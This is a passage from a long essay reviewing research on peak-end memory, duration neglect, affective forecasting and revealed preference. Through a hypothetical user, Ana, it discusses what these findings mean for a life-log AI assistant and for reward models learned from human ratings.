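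Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that knowledge, and on average they remembered the long trial as less uncomfortable. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. No student mentioned any benefit from the additional pain, and the researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have refused it.

People judge experiences very differently when they see the options side by side. In another experiment, people read series of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes, and judged each series by itself. They judged 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though it was the same experience with five more minutes of discomfort. When others chose directly between hypothetical short and long trials, they almost always chose the short one. This is a problem for a life-log, because reviews and diary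 entries usually judge one episode at a time.

### Days, holidays and the plain average

The experiments Kahneman and colleagues reviewed all used short episodes in which people were passive, and none mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. Ana's walk lasts four hours, takes effort, and begins badly and ends well. Her peak-end score of 5 therefore relies on the rule well outside the conditions in which researchers first established it.

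In the largest synthesis of research on the peak-end rule, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of .58 (95% confidence interval .49 to .66) between peak-end scores and later evaluations. That is a large effect by the standards of psychology, though it accounts for only about a third of the variation in evaluations. It held across all the conditions they examined. The beginning of an experience, its least intense part and its trend all predicted evaluations less well, and duration had essentially no effect.

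However, the plain average predicted evaluations about as well as the peak-end score. In most data the two are hard to tell apart, because an episode with a high peak tends to have a high average too. *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* cites a result by Cojuharenco and Ryvkin that the two rules can coincide when people differ from one another and their feelings persist from one moment to the next. For Ana, the average is higher for the video (1.75 to 0.75), but the peak-end score is higher for the walk (5 to 1.5). Her assistant can't use a correlation of .58 across many studies to determine which rule her memory follows. Duration neglect is the safer finding, since neither rule depends on an episode's length.

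For longer stretches of ordinary life, the average of people's feelings often predicts their evaluations better than the peak-end rule does. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* summarizes a study by Miron-Shatz (2009), which applied the Day Reconstruction Method to whole days in three national samples. The best predictor of how people evaluated a day was the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each episode lasted. They largely ignored how the day ended. Kemp, Burt and Furneaux (2008) tested the peak-end rule on holidays and found it a fair but not outstanding predictor. People's happiness during the most memorable or unusual 24 hours of the trip was a better predictor.

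The rule can also fail for small pleasures. In *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, Mah and Bernstein (2019) failed to replicate it in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97.

*If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence from daily life. It pooled four experience sampling studies, with 1,889 people and 131,575 reports. Participants reported how happy they felt four or five times a day for four weeks, then answered a retrospective question about their happiness. When the question was whether they felt happy in general, the average of their reports had a standardized weight of .52 in predicting the answer. The happiest report and the last report each had a weight of about .13. Adding these two reports to the model raised the share of variation it explained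 from 45.7% to 48.1%.

These figures probably understate the influence of peaks. Random prompts give a fair estimate of a person's average but often miss the best moment of the month. The six-point scale also left little room to measure peaks, since the average person's highest report was 5.5. The choice of end point matters too, and Scharbert and colleagues used the last report, whereas *Are Retrospective Assessments Means of People’s Experiences* averaged the last three to get a steadier figure.

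Continuous ratings avoid the problem of missed moments, and a new experiment that used them also supports the average. In *Understanding the relationship between retrospective soundscape attributes and continuous pleasantness and eventfulness* (Hou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 33 people experienced 30-second recordings of London streets and moved a cursor to show how pleasant and eventful the sound was. The ratings they gave afterwards best matched the average of the full 30 seconds, followed by the averages of the last ten seconds and the middle ten, with the first ten clearly the worst match. The comparison did not include peaks, and street noise rarely produces feelings as strong as a painful medical procedure does.

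The evidence for the rule is strongest for brief, intense episodes that people judge soon afterwards, but most of a life-log records milder experiences. An assistant that applied the peak-end formula to every rating would often do no better than one that treated each rating as an average, and for whole days it would probably do worse.

### Why memory might work this way

Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people judge an episode by constructing a representative moment and reacting to that. This moment is a composite in which the peak and the end are prominent. Because it has intensity but no duration, people's reaction to it ignores how long the episode lasted, even when they know its length.

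This could be a useful shortcut, because how bad something got may matter more than how long it lasted when deciding what to avoid next time. Rats that have received repeated electric shocks show more fear after stronger shocks but not after longer ones.

A different explanation comes from Robinson and Clore's (2002) accessibility model, in which people answer questions about a specific, recent episode by recalling it, but answer questions about a long or undefined period by consulting their beliefs about themselves. Ana might remember the view from the top when asked about last Saturday's walk, but when asked whether she likes walking, she might answer from her idea of herself as an outdoor person, which could be years out of date.

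Some evidence on timing fits this account. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes a study in which peak and end feelings predicted evaluations at first but lost their influence somewhere between three and seven weeks later, as people relied more on general knowledge about the event. But *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* notes that the delay before people rated the film clips did not affect the ratings.

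Scharbert and colleagues compared the accessibility model with a rival prediction. The rival prediction is that peaks and ends are a mental shortcut, so they should influence answers most when people respond quickly and least when a question makes them think. Under the accessibility model, peaks and ends influence answers because people recall specific episodes, so they should matter least for a general question, which people answer from belief. The researchers asked people whether they felt happy in general, whether they had felt happy over the past four weeks, and what their average response to the prompts had been.

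Single peak and end moments had the clearest influence on answers to the general question and no detectable influence on answers to the question about the average, which supports the shortcut theory. The pattern was less clear when the researchers defined the peak as a person's best week, which had a weight of .21 for the question about the average and .17 for the general one. The study shows that a question's wording affects how much particular moments influence the answer, but it does not rule out the accessibility model.

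An assistant should therefore not treat every retrospective remark as the same kind of evidence. If a user writes "What a view, worth every step" on the way down from a hike, the remark probably reflects the hike's most intense moment and its end, whereas "I've always loved hiking", said months later, may not reflect any particular hike.

There may also be a general gap between memory and experience. In the three samples where Scharbert and colleagues asked about the past four weeks or the average response, participants remembered being somewhat happier and considerably more anxious than their reports showed. Anvari, Moeck and colleagues, in *The “Memory-Experience Gap” for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias*, dispute the common assumption that such gaps come from a general tendency to overestimate past feelings. An assistant that scaled down all remembered emotion by a fixed amount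 would be relying on that assumption.

### What a system learns from ratings

Many AI systems learn what people want from their judgments of whole episodes. In reward modeling, people evaluate sequences of an agent's behavior, and the system works backward to a reward function for the individual steps. The usual method assumes that the person values each step separately and adds up the results:

G = R(step 1) + R(step 2) + ... + R(step T)

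G is the person's evaluation of the whole sequence, and R is the reward function the system is meant to learn. If people judge a sequence by its peak and end, this equation is wrong, and the system will assign the wrong values to the steps.

Suppose Ana watches a two-hour video and a four-hour one. Her enjoyment of each peaks at +2 and ends at +1, and she rates each 1.5. A system that assumes she adds up her feelings will infer that the short video is worth 0.75 an hour and the long one 0.375, and so that long videos are less enjoyable by the hour, although she may have enjoyed every hour equally until the last. It will infer an average of 1.25 an hour from her rating of 5 for the walk, and could not detect that the first hour was miserable.

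A system that only tries to earn high ratings avoids this arithmetic mistake, but it learns to weight experiences the way Ana's memory does. It has a reason to provide one very good moment and a good ending. It has little reason to improve the hours between them, and it would also leave out the café.

Bewley and Lecue, in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021), cite the peak-end rule as a threat to the additive assumption. As a partial remedy, they looped short video clips with no time limit so that people could review every part before judging. People could hardly review a whole holiday this way.

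In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) instead changed the equation so that the reward at each step also depends on a hidden state, a running summary of what has happened so far. This state could represent a fact about the world or the mood and memory of the person judging. In one test, a simulated agent earned a reward for reaching a treasure only if it had already collected a key, but its recorded position did not show whether it had the key. The system learned this dependence from scores for whole episodes.

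The method worked well on five such tasks, but a computer program generated all the scores, and none of the tasks reproduced the peak-end rule. Even if the method could learn how Ana's memory works, it would only predict her ratings more accurately. The same ratings could come from a preference for saving the best until last or from a tendency to forget the middle, and the assistant should respect the preference but perhaps not the forgetting.

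Ratings of AI assistants raise the same difficulty. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) evaluates satisfaction after each of the assistant's replies, partly because a few key turns may dominate the user's final impression. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) tried to predict ratings of whole conversations from ratings of individual turns, and found that a turn's position and length also affected how much it counted. Unlike people who only give a star rating at the end of a chat, its users had rated every turn just before they rated the conversation, which probably encouraged them to base the overall rating on the turn ratings.

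Sometimes designers build the weighting in deliberately. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to spare people the work of labeling their emotions throughout a recorded video game session. It predicts where feelings changed sharply, asks for labels only there, and fills in the rest by interpolation. In a study with 25 people, this reduced the workload without lowering the quality of the labels. The paper cites the peak-end rule in support of the approach, but the rule is a weak justification because it describes which moments people neglect when they judge an episode, and those moments are not necessarily easy to guess. If a life-log used this method and the software missed Ana's bad hour on the hill, nobody would ask her about it.

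Memory can also affect the choices in a log. In *Decision-making with distorted memory*, Mitsokapas and Harris (2021) analyzed a mathematical model of an agent that repeatedly picks one of two options and remembers only the best result each has produced. The more often the agent tries an option, the more chances that option has to set a new record, which makes the agent more likely to pick it again. Under some conditions the agent gets stuck with the option that is worse on average, and an observer who saw only its choices would conclude that it preferred that option. In one version of the model, moderate randomness in the agent's choices lets it escape.

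### Correcting a rating with a dense record

A rating alone can't be turned back into a total. Under the peak-end rule, a score of 5 fits both Ana's actual walk, which totals 3, and a walk on which all four hours felt like +5, which totals 20. Any correction needs information recorded during the episode, which a life-log may contain.

Duration is the easiest thing to correct, since a log records it exactly. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, then combining the answers. Ana's log already shows that the walk took four hours. If she says it averaged 0.75, the assistant multiplies the two and gets the correct total of 3. But if she answers with her peak-end impression of 5, the assistant gets 20, which is further from the correct total than the uncorrected 5.

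Scharbert and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging. Answers to the question about average responses tracked the true average more closely (.71) than answers about the past four weeks (.54) or about life in general (.68). But the participants had just spent four weeks reporting their happiness several times a day, and the question referred directly to those reports. Someone who has only worn a recorder may find it much harder to estimate an average.

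A more ambitious correction would estimate how Ana's own memory works. For a few months she would answer prompts during some episodes and rate the same episodes afterwards. The assistant could then fit an equation such as

rating = a × average + b × peak + c × end

and rearrange it to recover the average from later ratings:

average = (rating - b × peak - c × end) / a

Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Ana would rate the walk 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.3. If the assistant has the correct values for the peak and the end, both +5, it recovers the average of 0.75 exactly. If it uses +4 for the peak, it gets 1.5, double the true figure. Such errors grow as a shrinks, so the correction is least useful when the bias is strongest. If Ana's memory follows the peak-end rule perfectly, a is zero and the method fails, because her rating contains no information about the rest of the walk.

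It also assumes that the weights stay the same across different kinds of episodes. Scharbert and colleagues found different patterns for anxiety, stress and energy than for happiness, so weights from pleasant outings may not apply to dental appointments. The assistant also needs good evidence of the peak and the end, which a few random prompts are unlikely to provide.

Most importantly, the correction treats the influence of the peak and the end as an error. Ana might reply that the finish is the whole point of climbing a hill. Fitting an equation to her ratings can't settle whether to defer to her memory or to her momentary feelings.

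More simply, the assistant could leave more of the judgment to Ana by showing her both afternoons hour by hour and asking which she would rather repeat. People rarely neglect duration when they compare a short and a long trial side by side. This approach requires a record of how each hour felt, but no assumptions about how her memory weights the hours.

### A similar bias in reinforcement learning

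An AI system may overweight peaks even when nobody's memory is involved. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how valuable different situations are. They gave a small neural network a choice between two ten-step paths. The steady path paid 2 at every step. The other paid 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the rest. The steady path is better. It totals 20 against 16, or 16.05 against 12.81 when later rewards count slightly less, as they did in the experiment. Under the peak-end rule, the other path would score higher, at 8 against 2.

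Under certain settings, the network also valued the path with the peak more highly. This bias came from an interaction between two common techniques. Eligibility traces let a surprising reward change the network's estimates for earlier steps as well as the current one, and training with a fixed step size makes bigger surprises cause proportionally bigger changes. A reward of 10 changed the network's shared weights so much that it outweighed many small corrections from the steady path. The bias appeared when the trace reached back a moderate distance, and disappeared when the researchers used an optimizer that scales down unusually large changes.

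The researchers suggest that the human peak-end rule might have a similar origin. One toy problem is weak evidence for that idea, and the experiment did not isolate any effect of endings. The practical risk may also be small, because developers usually train large networks with the kind of optimizer that removed the bias. Still, the network ranked the paths wrongly even though it received an accurate reward at every step. An assistant with a perfect record of Ana's feelings could make the same mistake, so its designers would need to check its totals against a simple sum of the recorded values.

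## Forecasts of feeling and their errors

On Fridays, Ana expects to enjoy a walk more than an afternoon of video. Psychologists call this prediction an affective forecast, and predicted utility comes from such forecasts. A log contains many implicit ones. When Ana books a holiday, adds a tent to her wish list or tells her assistant to keep Sunday free, she is partly guessing how she will feel later. An assistant that treats these entries as evidence of her values will also learn the errors in her guesses.

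### Direction, intensity and duration

Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, divide a forecast into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotions it will involve, how intense they will be and how long they will last. People rarely get the first part wrong, according to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025). Ana, for example, knows that she will dislike dental surgery and like her birthday dinner. Most of the research concerns intensity and duration, and overestimating either is called the impact bias.

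The two errors have different consequences for total utility. Suppose Ana expects a bad performance review to make her feel -4 for five days, but she feels that way for only one. She predicted the intensity correctly but overestimated the total harm fivefold. If she asked her assistant to help her avoid the review, it might put in far more effort than the actual harm justified.

### A break-up, a lost job and a lost election

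Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked students at the University of Texas how happy they would be two months after a romantic relationship ended. The 194 students who had never had a break-up predicted an average of 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. The 36 students whose relationships had ended in the past two months reported 5.42, no lower than the forecasters' current happiness (5.27). Forecasts about a new relationship were much more accurate. Single students predicted 5.79 for six months into one, and students in relationships reported between 5.71 and 5.91.

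This study compared different people, so its result has other possible explanations. Students who would take a break-up badly may work harder to avoid one, and some of those who had been through one had presumably wanted it. The researchers therefore turned to university tenure, which almost all assistant professors want. Those waiting for a decision predicted that their happiness would average 3.42 over the five years after a refusal, but people who had failed to get tenure in the past five years reported 4.71. For the five years after that, forecasts and reports were close (4.97 and 5.23). The first comparison is weak because only seven people had recently failed to get tenure.

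A third study followed the same people over time. As voters left a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, a researcher asked how happy they would be a month later if each candidate won. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George W. Bush, had predicted an average happiness of 4.07 but reported 5.33 a month later. Bush's supporters were about as happy as they had expected. The researchers reached only 25 of the original 57 voters for the follow-up.

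Across the three studies, people clearly overestimated the effect of bad outcomes and barely overestimated the effect of good ones. If this pattern holds for Ana, the fears recorded in her log will be more exaggerated than the hopes.

### Immune neglect

Gilbert and colleagues explain the difference by saying that people are good at talking themselves out of misery but do not expect to do it. They find reasons why the job was wrong for them or the former partner was never right. The researchers call this capacity the psychological immune system, and the failure to allow for it immune neglect. The election study hints at this capacity. Richards's supporters predicted that their opinion of Bush would not change, but a month after the vote they rated him more highly as a governor than they had before (3.60 against 2.93 out of 7), although he had not yet taken office.

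A laboratory experiment tested the idea more directly. Women answered questions into a microphone to apply for a $25 job trying out products. Half believed that a single business student would decide, based on questions that had little to do with the job. The others believed that three students would hear answers to relevant questions and turn down an applicant only if all three agreed. Every applicant then received a rejection letter.

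One person's arbitrary decision is easier to dismiss than a unanimous verdict, but the forecasts did not reflect this. Both groups expected that ten minutes after a rejection, their happiness would be about 2 points below its starting level on a ten-point scale. By then, the women with the single judge were actually back at their starting level, while those with the panel were 1.26 points below it. Other applicants who had made no forecasts reported similar feelings, so forecasting itself probably did not cause the result.

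Immune neglect could distort a life-log for years. If Ana dreads rejection, she may tell her assistant not to show her jobs she is unlikely to get. That instruction would look like a preference for security, but it might rest on an exaggerated idea of how bad a rejection feels the next day. She would then apply for fewer jobs and have fewer chances to test that idea.

### Focalism

People also overestimate how long good news will please them, and immune neglect cannot explain this error. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) propose in *Focalism* that people think about one event and forget that the rest of life will carry on around it.

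In one study, 27 football fans at the University of Virginia predicted, about two months before a game, how happy they would be the day after a win. Some first estimated how much time they would spend in class, with friends, at meals and so on during a day just after the game. Fans who skipped this exercise expected to be 1.43 points above their usual happiness on a nine-point scale, but after their team won they were 0.14 points below it. Fans who did the exercise predicted a rise of only 0.08 points and ended up 0.54 points below their usual level, and this difference between forecast and outcome was small enough to be chance. With so few people, the evidence that the exercise improved accuracy is only suggestive.

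In a separate study, fans listed what they had been thinking about on the Monday or Tuesday after a weekend game. Only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned the game.

Kahneman and colleagues describe a related mistake. Most people overestimate how miserable paraplegics are, perhaps because they imagine becoming paraplegic rather than living that way for years. Similarly, shoppers may judge a purchase by the pleasure of getting it rather than by what owning it will be like. A wish list is an especially poor guide to what people will enjoy owning, since they add to it while imagining getting the item.

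An assistant could easily use the fans' exercise. Before asking Ana how she would feel after losing a tennis final, it could show her her calendar for the week after the match.

### The dispute over what the question means

In a typical study of the impact bias, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" afterwards. After the event, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people understood the two questions differently. Someone who has just imagined an election defeat may answer the first question by predicting how they will feel about the defeat. A month later, with no mention of the election, they answer the second question about life as a whole. The two answers would then differ even if the person had predicted their feelings perfectly.

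Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students before and after Barack Obama's victory over John McCain in 2008. They randomly assigned students to questions about their feelings in general or their feelings about the result. The wording did not affect the forecasts, but it strongly affected the later reports. McCain's supporters reported feeling much happier than they had predicted when asked about their feelings in general, but as unhappy as they had predicted when asked about Obama's victory. The correlation between forecast and report was .89 for the question about the result and .30 for the general one.

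In a follow-up, the researchers asked 99 students the general question and then asked what they thought it meant. About three-quarters interpreted it as being about how they would feel when the election came to mind.

Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated this objection in 1998. In their view, someone who forgets that they will soon be thinking about other things has made a real error, the same one as focalism. Levine and colleagues reply that answering a question wrongly differs from answering a different question. To separate the two, they asked students to predict their happiness after an exam result. Some students were first asked how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made it clearer that the next question concerned their happiness in general. The extra questions cut the overestimate by two-thirds among students who did worse than they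 had hoped and removed it among the others.

The researchers also combined 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. The overestimate had an effect size of 0.80 when participants were asked after a delay how they felt in general, 0.37 when they were asked after a delay how they felt about the event, and almost exactly zero when they were asked about the event immediately. By a common convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

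Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that the analysis had left out studies that contradicted it, misclassified others, and included experiments designed to shrink the bias. They calculated the bias at 0.53 for delayed questions about the event and 0.50 for immediate ones. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, replied that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded studies selectively, and that general questions after a delay still produced the largest errors.

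The reply also reported a new experiment in which some people read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and predicted how bad the full article would make them feel, while others read the article. Forecasts averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who rated their feelings straight after reading averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower, but those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. Even a short distraction can therefore make a fairly accurate forecast look like a large overestimate.

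Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood. They disagree about whether people also misjudge how they will feel while thinking about it. For an assistant, these are two quantities, and it needs to know which one the user has predicted. Suppose Ana correctly expects to feel 4 points worse whenever she thinks about a lost promotion. If she thinks about it for 5% of the following week, and feels as usual the rest of the time, her average for the week falls by

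0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points

An assistant that read her forecast as an average for the whole week would overstate the loss by a factor of 20. Her prediction about Saturday is ambiguous in the same way. She is right that she would "enjoy the walk more" if she means the moment she is picturing, probably the view from the top, but wrong if she is comparing four hours of walking with four hours on the sofa.

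People may have good reasons to care about the intensity of future feelings. *Using emotion to guide decisions* found that, in choices such as which medical residency or college to apply for, people relied more on intensity than on frequency or duration, and also forecast it more accurately. Medical students who forecast intensity well were more satisfied with their residency several months later. This is a correlation, but it suggests that an assistant should not discard such forecasts merely because they are poor estimates of average mood.

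### Forecasts of ordinary days

Elections and tenure decisions are rare, whereas an assistant would mostly deal with how people will feel tomorrow or next week. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 people each evening to predict how they would feel the next day. Participants were also prompted to report their feelings nine times a day for seven days, which produced 9,251 reports. On a scale from 0 to 100, people overestimated their good feelings by 3.3 points and their bad feelings by 5.7. Their forecasts for the whole week were less accurate, overestimating bad feelings by 16 points.

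Earlier studies of this kind found errors in opposite directions. Moeck and colleagues cite two in which people overestimated both good and bad feelings over the coming week, and another in which people underestimated both over two weeks.

The errors for single days are small, but someone who predicted their usual mood every evening would also have small errors, even if they couldn't tell a good day from a bad one in advance. So Moeck and colleagues also measured relative accuracy, which is how well changes in a person's forecasts match changes in their feelings. When people forecast good feelings 10 points above their usual forecast, their good feelings were only about 2.6 points above usual. For bad feelings, the figure was 2.5. The researchers conclude that people are reasonably accurate. The forecasts did contain real information, but they overstated the changes in feeling about fourfold.

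This result suggests a correction. Let b be the fraction of a change in forecast that shows up in experience, V the variance of a person's mood from day to day, and F the variance of their forecasts. If the assistant has removed any constant overestimate, three ways to predict tomorrow's mood have the following average squared errors.

| Prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Take the forecast at face value | V + (1 - 2b)F |
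| Ignore it and predict the person's usual mood | V |
| Add only the fraction b of the forecast change | V - b²F |

Whenever b is below 0.5, a person's usual mood is a better prediction than their own forecast taken literally. With b at about 0.26, an assistant that used only Ana's average should do better than one that took her forecasts literally. It would do better still by adding to her average about a quarter of the difference between her forecast and her usual forecast. If her good feelings average 45 and she forecasts a day 20 points above her usual forecast, the assistant should expect 45 + 0.26 × 20, or about 50.

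This calculation uses an average over 209 people, and Ana's own b could be higher or lower. It also assumes the assistant already knows her usual mood, which would take weeks of prompts to establish.

Forecasts about particular events deserve more weight. Each morning for two weeks in Moeck and colleagues' second study, 69 people named the event they were least looking forward to and predicted how it would make them feel. That evening, they rated how it had made them feel. They expected slightly more bad feeling and less good feeling than they later reported, by about 0.15 points on a five-point scale. For these events, b was 0.48 for bad feelings and 0.61 for good ones, so a forecast was about as useful as the person's average or somewhat better.

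However, the second study compared forecasts with memories from the same evening, and people may base both on the same recollections of similar events. In the first study, forecasts of bad feelings were 5.7 points higher than reports made during the day, but matched how people remembered the day that evening. If an assistant checked Ana's forecasts only against what she said afterwards, it could conclude that she had no bias.

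### Projection bias

Forecasts can also go wrong because the person will be in a different state when the time comes. People who shop while hungry buy too much food, and someone packing on a hot afternoon may leave out a sweater. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed a simple model:

predicted value = (1 - a) × value in the future state + a × value in the present state

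The number *a* measures the strength of the bias. If it is 0, the forecast is correct, and if it is 1, the person assumes they will want exactly what they want now.

Suppose a snack is worth 8 to Ana when she is hungry and 2 when she is full. At noon, while hungry, she orders one for three o'clock, when she will be full from lunch. If a is 0.5, she predicts a value of

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5

The snack will be worth 2 to her when it arrives. A system that treats her order as a reliable measure of the snack's value will overstate that value by 3. More orders would not correct the error if she always placed them before lunch.

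A log that records mealtimes could help to correct the error. Rearranging the model gives

value in the future state = (predicted value - a × value in the present state) / (1 - a)

which recovers the correct value of 2. To estimate a, the assistant could compare what Ana says a three o'clock snack is worth to her before lunch and after it. Before lunch she says 5 and after lunch she says 2. That difference of 3 is half of the 6-point difference between her hungry and full values, so a is 0.5. The answer is sensitive to this estimate, and if the assistant used 0.3 instead, it would value the snack at 3.7. It would also need to ask her for these values, because an order shows only that she thought the snack was worth its price.

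In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested the snack example by asking employees at several workplaces to choose a snack for delivery a week later. People who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, even if it would arrive when they were usually full.

*Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), by Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang, provides the best-known field evidence. It analyzed mail orders for cold-weather items and found that customers were about 4% more likely to return an item when the temperature on the day they ordered it was 30°F lower, as one would expect if cold days made people overestimate how much they would want a warm coat later. The effect is small, but many regretted purchases are probably never returned, because plenty of people keep clothes they hardly wear.

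In the model, a prediction always falls between the present value and the future one, so people know which way their tastes will change and only underestimate how far. People often predict less well than this. Kahneman and colleagues cite two experiments in which people repeatedly ate yogurt or ice cream, or listened to music, for a week and could not accurately predict how this would change their tastes. They also note that most people do not know how much familiarity can increase enjoyment. If Ana expects to tire of an album that will in fact grow on her, no value of a between 0 and 1 describes her mistake.

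### When a record could forecast better than its owner

People do not reliably learn from experience that their forecasts are too extreme. According to *Time heals all wounds?*, they overestimate their reactions even to kinds of events they have been through before, probably because unusual instances come to mind most easily. A log keeps the ordinary instances too. Suppose Ana has been to 20 work dinners, and 19 felt like +1 and one like -4. If she remembers the bad one, she will dread the next dinner, even though the average in her log is +0.75.

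An assistant has the best chance of improving on her forecast under these conditions:

- The event resembles many earlier ones, and the log contains reports of how those felt at the time.
- The assistant knows something about her future state that she is likely to overlook, such as how little she will have slept.
- She is predicting an average over hours or days, rather than a single intense moment.

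The first condition excludes most existing logs, because they record the dinners but not the feelings. Even a log that records feelings covers only the dinners Ana attended. If she skipped the ones she had most reason to dread, the average of 0.75 is too high for the next invitation she wants to decline.

Ana may also know things that are not in the log. She might expect to hate Thursday's dinner because a former boss will be there, and an assistant that averaged 20 dinners without him would not account for that. She has no record of her own to consult about having a first child or moving abroad, but other people's experiences may help. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues found in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009) that women predicted their enjoyment of a speed date more accurately from another woman's rating of the man than from his photograph and profile.

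Applying the same correction to everyone's forecasts would not work. People with depression often expect too little pleasure and lack the usual optimistic bias, according to *Affective forecasting dynamics as an early intervention target in depression*. An assistant that automatically lowered every user's forecasts of pleasure could make these people's forecasts less accurate. It would have to estimate each person's errors separately, and might need to do so again if their health changed.

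None of these experiments compared a person's forecasts with those of an AI system that had access to their log. The football study shows that a reminder of everyday life can make a forecast less extreme, and Moeck and colleagues' figures imply that a simple average could be more accurate than many daily predictions. Neither result establishes that a life-log assistant would predict Ana's feelings better than she does, and that question comes before whether the assistant should be allowed to overrule her.

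The test would be fairly easy to run. Each evening, Ana and her assistant would predict how she would feel during particular events the next day, without seeing each other's answers. Ana would then report her feelings when prompted during those events, which would show whose predictions were closer. The assistant would also have to do better than always predicting her usual mood, since otherwise the log would add nothing to the forecast.

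## Why choices diverge from feelings and memories

People's forecasts are often wrong, so an assistant might do better to rely on what they do rather than what they say. Ana predicts she would enjoy the walk more, but she usually puts on a video. Economists who infer values from such choices rely on revealed preference, the principle that people value the option they pick at least as much as any other they could have had. Paul Samuelson proposed the approach in 1938 to study demand without measuring pleasure.

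The principle suits a life-log because it records choices without anyone having to answer a prompt. People also give up time or money when they choose, which they usually don't when they only talk. Economists can also test choices for consistency. If someone picks A over B and B over C, but then C over A, no single ranking fits their behavior. But consistent choices can still be bad, as they would be if the man with amnesia always used the toaster that shocked him.

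A choice shows what a person was most inclined to do at that moment, among the options they noticed. To learn values from choices, an assistant must also assume that a choice shows what the person values, which is wrong when something else drove the choice. Researchers have looked for such cases by recording choices, or something close to them, alongside another signal.

### Choosing from memory

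*What to Do on Spring Break?* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003) followed 41 students before, during and after a vacation. Two weeks before the break, the students predicted how much they would enjoy it and how strongly they would feel ten emotions, half of them pleasant. During the trip, which lasted eight days on average, a handheld computer prompted them seven times a day to record how they felt. They looked back on the trip a few days after it ended and again at four weeks. About a week after that, they answered, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether they would take the same vacation again, knowing what they now knew.

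Students who had enjoyed the trip more at the time were keener to repeat it. But in a path analysis, which estimates how much each measure contributes when the others stay constant, only remembered experience directly predicted the wish to go again. Feelings during the trip affected that wish by influencing the memory. This is surprising because the reports from the trip combined dozens of answers and were much more reliable than a single report made afterward. Students' expectations also affected their memories, even after accounting for how the trip had felt.

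With 41 people, the study could easily have missed a small direct effect of feelings during the trip. The final memory rating and the wish to repeat the trip were both judgments of the whole vacation, made about a week apart, so they were likely to agree to some extent. Nobody actually booked another trip, either. The cold-water experiment did involve a real choice, and most students chose to repeat the longer trial, which is consistent with the vacation study's findings.

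Several entries in a behavioral log can agree without being independent evidence of what a person enjoyed. Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, argue that people's expectations, choices and memories tend to agree with one another, which makes it harder to learn from experience. Suppose Ana writes a fond review of a resort, tells a friend she would love to go back, and books another week there. An assistant might count these as three separate signs that she enjoys the place. If all three came from her memory of the last evening, they are one piece of evidence, and none of them records how she felt during the week.

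Choices that depend on memory carry over its neglect of duration. Choices that depend on a forecast carry over errors such as projection bias.

### Choosing by mood

People do chores such as washing the dishes even when other activities would feel better. In *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities*, Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues (2016) examined how mood affects what people do next. Users of a French-language phone app reported at random times how they felt, from 0 to 100, and which of 25 activities they were doing. For the 28,212 people who had answered two prompts in a row within 12 hours, the researchers tested whether mood at the first prompt predicted activity at the second, after allowing for the time, the day and what they had been doing before.

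People in a low mood tended to turn to activities that were followed by a better mood. When mood was 10 points lower, the odds of later doing sport were 13% higher and the odds of going out into nature 9% higher. People in a good mood were more likely to take on activities that lowered it. When mood was 10 points higher, the odds of working rose by 5% and the odds of housework by 4%.

Small changes in odds add up across the mood scale. The researchers calculate that an average person who scored 10 on a Sunday morning would have a 4.3% chance of walking in nature that afternoon, compared with 2.1% for someone who scored 90. For cleaning the apartment, the chances were 4.4% and 5.6%. Taquet and colleagues call this pattern hedonic flexibility and suggest it helps people trade short-term pleasure for long-term benefit. The study was not an experiment, and they acknowledge that something related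 to mood, such as tiredness, could explain part of the pattern.

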